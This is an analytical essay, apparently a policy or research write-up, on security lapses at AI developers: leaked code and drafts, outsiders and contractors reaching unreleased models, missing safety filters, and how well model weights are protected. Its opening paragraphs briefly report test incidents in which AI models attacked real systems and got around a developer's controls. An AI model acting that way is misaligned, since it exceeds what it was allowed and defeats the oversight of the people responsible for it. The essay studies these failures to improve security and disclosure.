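The incidents at Irregular probably would not have been reportable under SB 53 either, because they caused no known injuries or catastrophic damage. They fit the EU code's five-day category better because the models attacked real systems, but it is unclear whether the code's reference to cyberattacks includes attacks by a model during a test. Anthropic publicly disclosed its incidents six days after finding them, and OpenAI disclosed its own six days after hearing from Irregular.

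The Hugging Face incident comes closest to a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law's fourth category of such incidents does not require injury, and the models got around OpenAI's controls. The incident would qualify only if the models had also deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish only an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

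## What these errors show about the protection of weights and internal models

Developers rarely have to report internal errors, so outsiders must judge the security of weights and unreleased models largely from mistakes with websites and software packages. These mistakes are weak evidence about the security of weights, which companies keep on separate systems with extra controls. They are better evidence about access to unreleased models, because staff and contractors reach those models through accounts, menus and settings much like the ones that failed.

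### The case for a connection

Bearman (2026), in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, argued that Anthropic's recent blunders "demonstrate a low baseline security posture", citing the Mythos draft, the Claude Code source and the outsiders' use of Mythos Preview. The article appeared on 21 May in *The Attack Surface*, a newsletter from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An expert at RUSI, a British defence think tank, said it was "really a humiliation" for Anthropic that people had reached Mythos Preview so quickly and by such unsophisticated means. Roy Paz of LayerX had also told Nolan that Anthropic seemed to lack the usual checks on releases.

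The connection is plausible partly because the same executives set the pace of work across a company. Anthropic's chief commercial officer linked the Claude Code error to the fast release cycle, and the people who move models between systems probably face similar deadlines. If one team gets used to publishing without a second person's review, others may become careless about approvals too.

The errors also came from trusted staff who apparently meant no harm. A background check may identify an applicant with ties to a competitor, but not one who will forget a setting. An engineer authorized to handle weights can make the same kind of mistake as one who packages Claude Code.

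Anthropic made the source-map error twice, which is more troubling than either exposure alone. The repeat suggests that after the first incident, the company did not add a check that kept working when its tools changed. A company cannot undo a leak of its weights, so it needs to learn from small failures to protect them.

Minor leaks can also help outsiders reach something more valuable. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the Discord group guessed the location of Mythos Preview using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

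Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists the company's security goals as of May 2026, describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and concludes that the company has to get many small things right. This supports Bearman's view, but a weakness endangers the weights only if it is in the systems that protect them. As far as anyone knows, the public store of blog images did not give access to the servers that hold the weights.

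Some commenters in the forum thread *The Claude Code Source Leak* suspected that the two March exposures had a common cause, such as overwork or "enemy action". There is no evidence of sabotage. The errors were also further apart than the news reports about them, since someone had apparently published the Mythos post in the CMS by 13 March, more than two weeks before the faulty package. Overwork is a more reasonable explanation, but outsiders cannot easily test it.

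### Why weights may be better protected

Some commentators thought the Claude Code leak was less serious than it looked. Boran (2026), in *Anthropic didn't lose the model. It lost the moat*, called it a valuable lesson but not a breach. (A "moat" is an advantage that keeps competitors out.) Boran's assessment is right about the material that leaked, but Bearman was concerned about future leaks.

A more relevant objection is that websites, packages and weights are on different systems, which a sensible company guards differently. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop people from stealing weights. For code repositories that contain weights or security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures and a designated team for critical parts.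 It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. A company that concentrates its security staff on weights could easily have a carelessly run website.

Source code is also harder to protect than weights, which, as RAND notes, a company can keep in one secure place. Hundreds of engineers may need to read the code to do their work, but few need a copy of the weights. A code leak therefore partly reflects how hard code is to contain.

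Bearman puts frontier AI companies at roughly level 3 on the five-level scale that RAND set out in 2024, which is a less damning assessment than the phrase "low baseline" suggests. At level 3, a system can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not well-resourced states. Bearman wants companies to reach level 4, which should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. The levels describe which attackers a system can resist, not how often staff make mistakes, so a company could reach level 4 and still publish something by accident.

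The Mythos Preview incident offers some direct evidence that access controls can fail without exposing weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes contractors at data-labelling companies who exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. This is probably Anthropic's account of the Discord group's access. If so, the incident was partly a break-in, not just a lucky guess. The contractors could use the model for about two weeks, but Anthropic found that nobody had taken any weights.

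### How small error rates add up

Suppose a company publishes 300 versions of a program, and each release has a 1 in 500 chance of exposing something by mistake. These numbers are only illustrative. If p is the chance of an error in one release and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each release here has a 99.8% chance of exposing nothing, so the chance that all 300 expose nothing is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. That leaves about a 45% chance of at least one exposure.

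A second check can reduce this risk a lot, but only if it still works when the release process has failed:

| Second check | Chance of at least one exposure in 300 releases |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Independent, catches 90% of errors | 6% |
| Catches 90% of errors, except that half of all errors also disable it | 28% |
| Relies on the same faulty setting as the release | 45% |

Bioweapon filters were missing from the platforms of Anthropic's contractors for eleven months because of a flag meant only for internal use. The Next Web reports that this one flag turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of the conversations that the filters should have stopped. A log that did not depend on the flag could have revealed the problem in the first week.

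Two known errors give only a rough estimate of p for Claude Code. Published accounts of the leaks do not seem to include the total number of versions, and the total cannot be inferred from "2.1.88" because the numbering restarts with each series. If Anthropic had released one version a day between February 2025 and March 2026, there would have been about 400, and two errors would suggest a rate of 1 in 200. With only two errors, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 1,650 to 1 in 55.

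Even that range is valid only if the error rate stayed the same. The 2025 error was in the first public version, before the team had much of a release routine, while the 2026 error came when the team was publishing almost daily. The reported third exposure in September 2025, if it happened, would raise the estimate by half.

The formula also applies to weights, with different numbers. Developers do not publish closed weights, but they have to move them between computing clusters and presumably to the cloud companies that sell their models. If a company made 1,000 such transfers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one serious mistake would be about 1%. That is far below 45%, but it could still be unacceptable if the mistake meant permanently losing control of a dangerous model.

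### How common such errors are elsewhere

The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches across many industries. Its *2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes 1,750 of 22,624 breaches, or 7.7%, to "miscellaneous errors". (One passage gives the share as nearly 9%, which does not match these counts.) The most common errors were sending data to the wrong recipient, misconfiguring a system and losing something that held data, followed closely by publishing errors.

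By Verizon's definitions, Anthropic's open file store was a misconfiguration (putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls), and the Claude Code package was a publishing error (mistakenly placing private data on a public server). Both are ordinary mistakes that companies in many industries make.

Staff who misused their access caused 766 breaches, and honest mistakes caused more than twice as many. Convenience was the most common motive for misuse, at 60%. Verizon gives the example of an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. A developer that guards only against spies among its staff would therefore overlook more common causes of breaches.

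Errors accounted for 8% of breaches according to the summary of the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, down from 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in the 2024 edition. This decline probably does not mean that staff have become more careful, because Verizon writes that errors caused breaches slightly more often than in the previous year. Over the same three editions, the share of breaches in its "system intrusion" category, which covers more complex attacks, rose from 36% to 61%.

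These figures cannot replace the 1 in 500 in the illustration, because they are shares of known breaches, not chances per release. They also mostly concern personal data, which was involved in 98% of the error breaches, probably in part because many laws require companies to disclose such cases. Companies have much less reason to disclose that they briefly exposed source code or a model, so Verizon's data may miss many such errors.

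### The size of weights and limits on outgoing data

Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, but one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, about 33,000 times the size of the 60 MB source map in the Claude Code package. An engineer can add 60 MB to a package without noticing, but would probably notice a 2-terabyte upload that took hours.

Anthropic uses this difference in size as a protection. Its 2025 security report describes limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold weights. If someone tries to send out a very large file, the transfer takes a long time, and the unusual traffic can alert security staff, who can block it. The effect depends on the limit:

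| Speed of outgoing data | 60 MB source map | 2 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Half a second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 48 seconds | 18.5 days |

A strict limit could give a company more than two weeks to notice its weights leaving, but it would do almost nothing to protect source code. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about weight leaks from the Claude Code leak.

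A model's size protects it less if someone first converts it to a smaller format. At half a byte per parameter, the same model would take up 500 gigabytes, and someone could copy it out in under five days at the slower speed. Size also offers little protection once the files are on a public site with a fast connection, as the copies of WizardLM-2 showed.

The limits also have exceptions, because a company has to allow some large transfers, such as those to a cloud partner. A mistake in an approved transfer would not look unusual. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and wrote that it expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as ongoing work.

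According to Bearman, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described limits enforced in the network, whereas RAND's level 4 calls for enforcement in hardware. Staff can change a network setting by mistake more easily than they can replace a physical device. In April 2026, Anthropic went further and blocked most outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Keeping weights on a network with no outside connection would be safer still. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that this might eventually be necessary, but in its roadmap a year later it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The company aims to broadly strengthen the security of its internal systems by July 2027. It also wrote in the roadmap that AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the most valuable models may arrive before Anthropic finishes these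 improvements.

### Two-person approval

Anthropic also requires two people to agree before anyone gets access to weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key and explain why they need access, and a second person must approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic discussed this control in July 2023, before RAND published its scale.

The rule can prevent accidents as well as theft, because it keeps weights out of the folders where people do everyday work. An engineer without standing access to weights cannot accidentally include them in an npm package or upload a parent directory that contains them. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page to give researchers tools that work without direct access to weights, which would make requests for access rarer.

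Requiring a second person's approval does less to prevent mistakes after access begins. The approver judges the request but may not see the commands that follow. Suppose an engineer gets permission to copy a model to a partner's cloud and picks a storage location that is open to the public. The weights become public even though the approver was right to agree to the transfer. Both people may also trust the same wrong label, such as a folder named "private" that isn't, and then the approver adds no protection. To catch this error before any files move, a script would have to test whether an outside account can read the destination.

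Anthropic's security standard, which is about theft, also leaves out some of the people who could cause such an accident. It covers protection against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it. Two-person approval still applies to sophisticated insiders, but they are the people most able to publish weights by mistake. A company could therefore meet the standard without having shown that it can prevent such mistakes.

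Whether Anthropic meets the standard is disputed. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company probably falls short of its own commitments on protecting weights. Outsiders cannot settle this from public documents, since Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap to avoid helping attackers. Bearman found some evidence that OpenAI is taking similar steps, but fewer public details.

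### Access to internal models

The recent errors are more informative about internal models than about weights, because companies can lock weights away but must let employees and some testers and contractors use the models. The o1, Codex and Mythos Preview incidents were all failures to control who could use a model.

The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through the contractor platforms with the missing filters, and that Anthropic left the vetting to outside companies. Presumably far fewer people handle weights. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that after the Mythos Preview incident, companies needed to limit access to their most important systems even further.

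Anthropic also treats mistakes by its own staff as a current risk. In August 2026 it wrote that it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than the company intended. Selecting the wrong version of a model inside the company is much the same mistake as enabling the wrong version for customers.

Reports about unreleased models have made accidental exposure a more serious concern. In November, Mills reported, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release some internal models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. This doesn't show that the companies control access poorly. But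 outsiders reached o1 five weeks before its launch, whereas a company may never be ready to release a model that its own staff consider unsafe.

Anthropic has a model that it does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos. The Next Web adds that "Model 2" is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Outsiders who gained access to it could therefore discover dangerous abilities before Anthropic did. The lack of a release plan does not prove that the model is dangerous, because it might simply be specialised for internal tasks, as Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

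Bearman argues that companies should protect some internal models more strictly than their best public one. These include versions without safeguards, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and models adapted for hacking. OpenAI's safety framework requires additional protection during development for models that reach or are likely to reach its "Critical" level of capability. Bearman objects that a less capable version without safeguards could also be more dangerous than any model on sale, and that a company may never test a version it built only for research.

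Bearman therefore recommends that companies keep a full inventory of their internal models and assess each one. This would also help prevent accidental exposure, because a server can refuse outsiders access to every unreleased model only if someone has registered each version and listed its permitted users. A forgotten research version with old permissions could stay accessible for months.

A developer can cut off access to a model only after learning of the problem. Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks, and the company found out only through an outside tip. Bearman cites an estimate that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If a model can help with such work, outsiders may be able to use it to exploit a flaw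 in less time than this route was open.

### Errors that outsiders do not see

A source map in a popular package is easy to find, and the person who finds it has good reason to announce it. If an employee briefly gives the wrong team access to a model, nobody outside the company may ever hear of it. The public record therefore overrepresents errors with websites and packages, and understates the total number of errors.

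Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that the contractor platforms still had no bioweapon filters when the company published its previous report in February. The February report did not mention the gap. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Without the August report, outsiders would probably not know about the missing filters.

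The August report was incomplete too. Anthropic used its Mythos 5 model to compare a draft with internal documents and messages, and published the model's criticisms. According to The Next Web, one criticism was that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the incidents most informative about whether its models behave as intended, when it could have published a less detailed version.

The number of known incidents is a poor basis for ranking developers by security, because a company that discloses its errors can look less careful than one that keeps quiet. Anthropic appears in more of the known incidents than its competitors, but it has also published more about its own failures. The Next Web noted that no rival had released anything comparable about its safeguards. Many people also search Anthropic's products for hidden features, especially since the Mythos leak.

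Outsiders who find an exposure may not be the first to do so. Verizon writes that misconfigured data stores are most often found by security researchers, but that nobody knows how often other people found the same data earlier, copied it and told no one. The same uncertainty applies to the Mythos draft, which had probably been readable for 13 days before Fortune contacted Anthropic.

No accidental publication of closed weights is known, which is encouraging, but the error rate could still be significant. If companies had made 1,000 transfers of weights without a single mistake, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 270, by the same 95% standard as before. Outsiders don't know how many transfers companies have made or whether all of them went well.

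Developers could make this easier to judge, without revealing anything useful to attackers, by publishing how many releases and transfers of weights they made in a year, how many each check stopped, and how many exceptions to their security rules remained open. For example, the error in March 2026 would look like a rare miss by a working system if automated checks had stopped 20 faulty Claude Code packages, but if they had stopped none, it would be doubtful that the checks worked at all. The outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could ask for these numbers even if the companies do not publish them.
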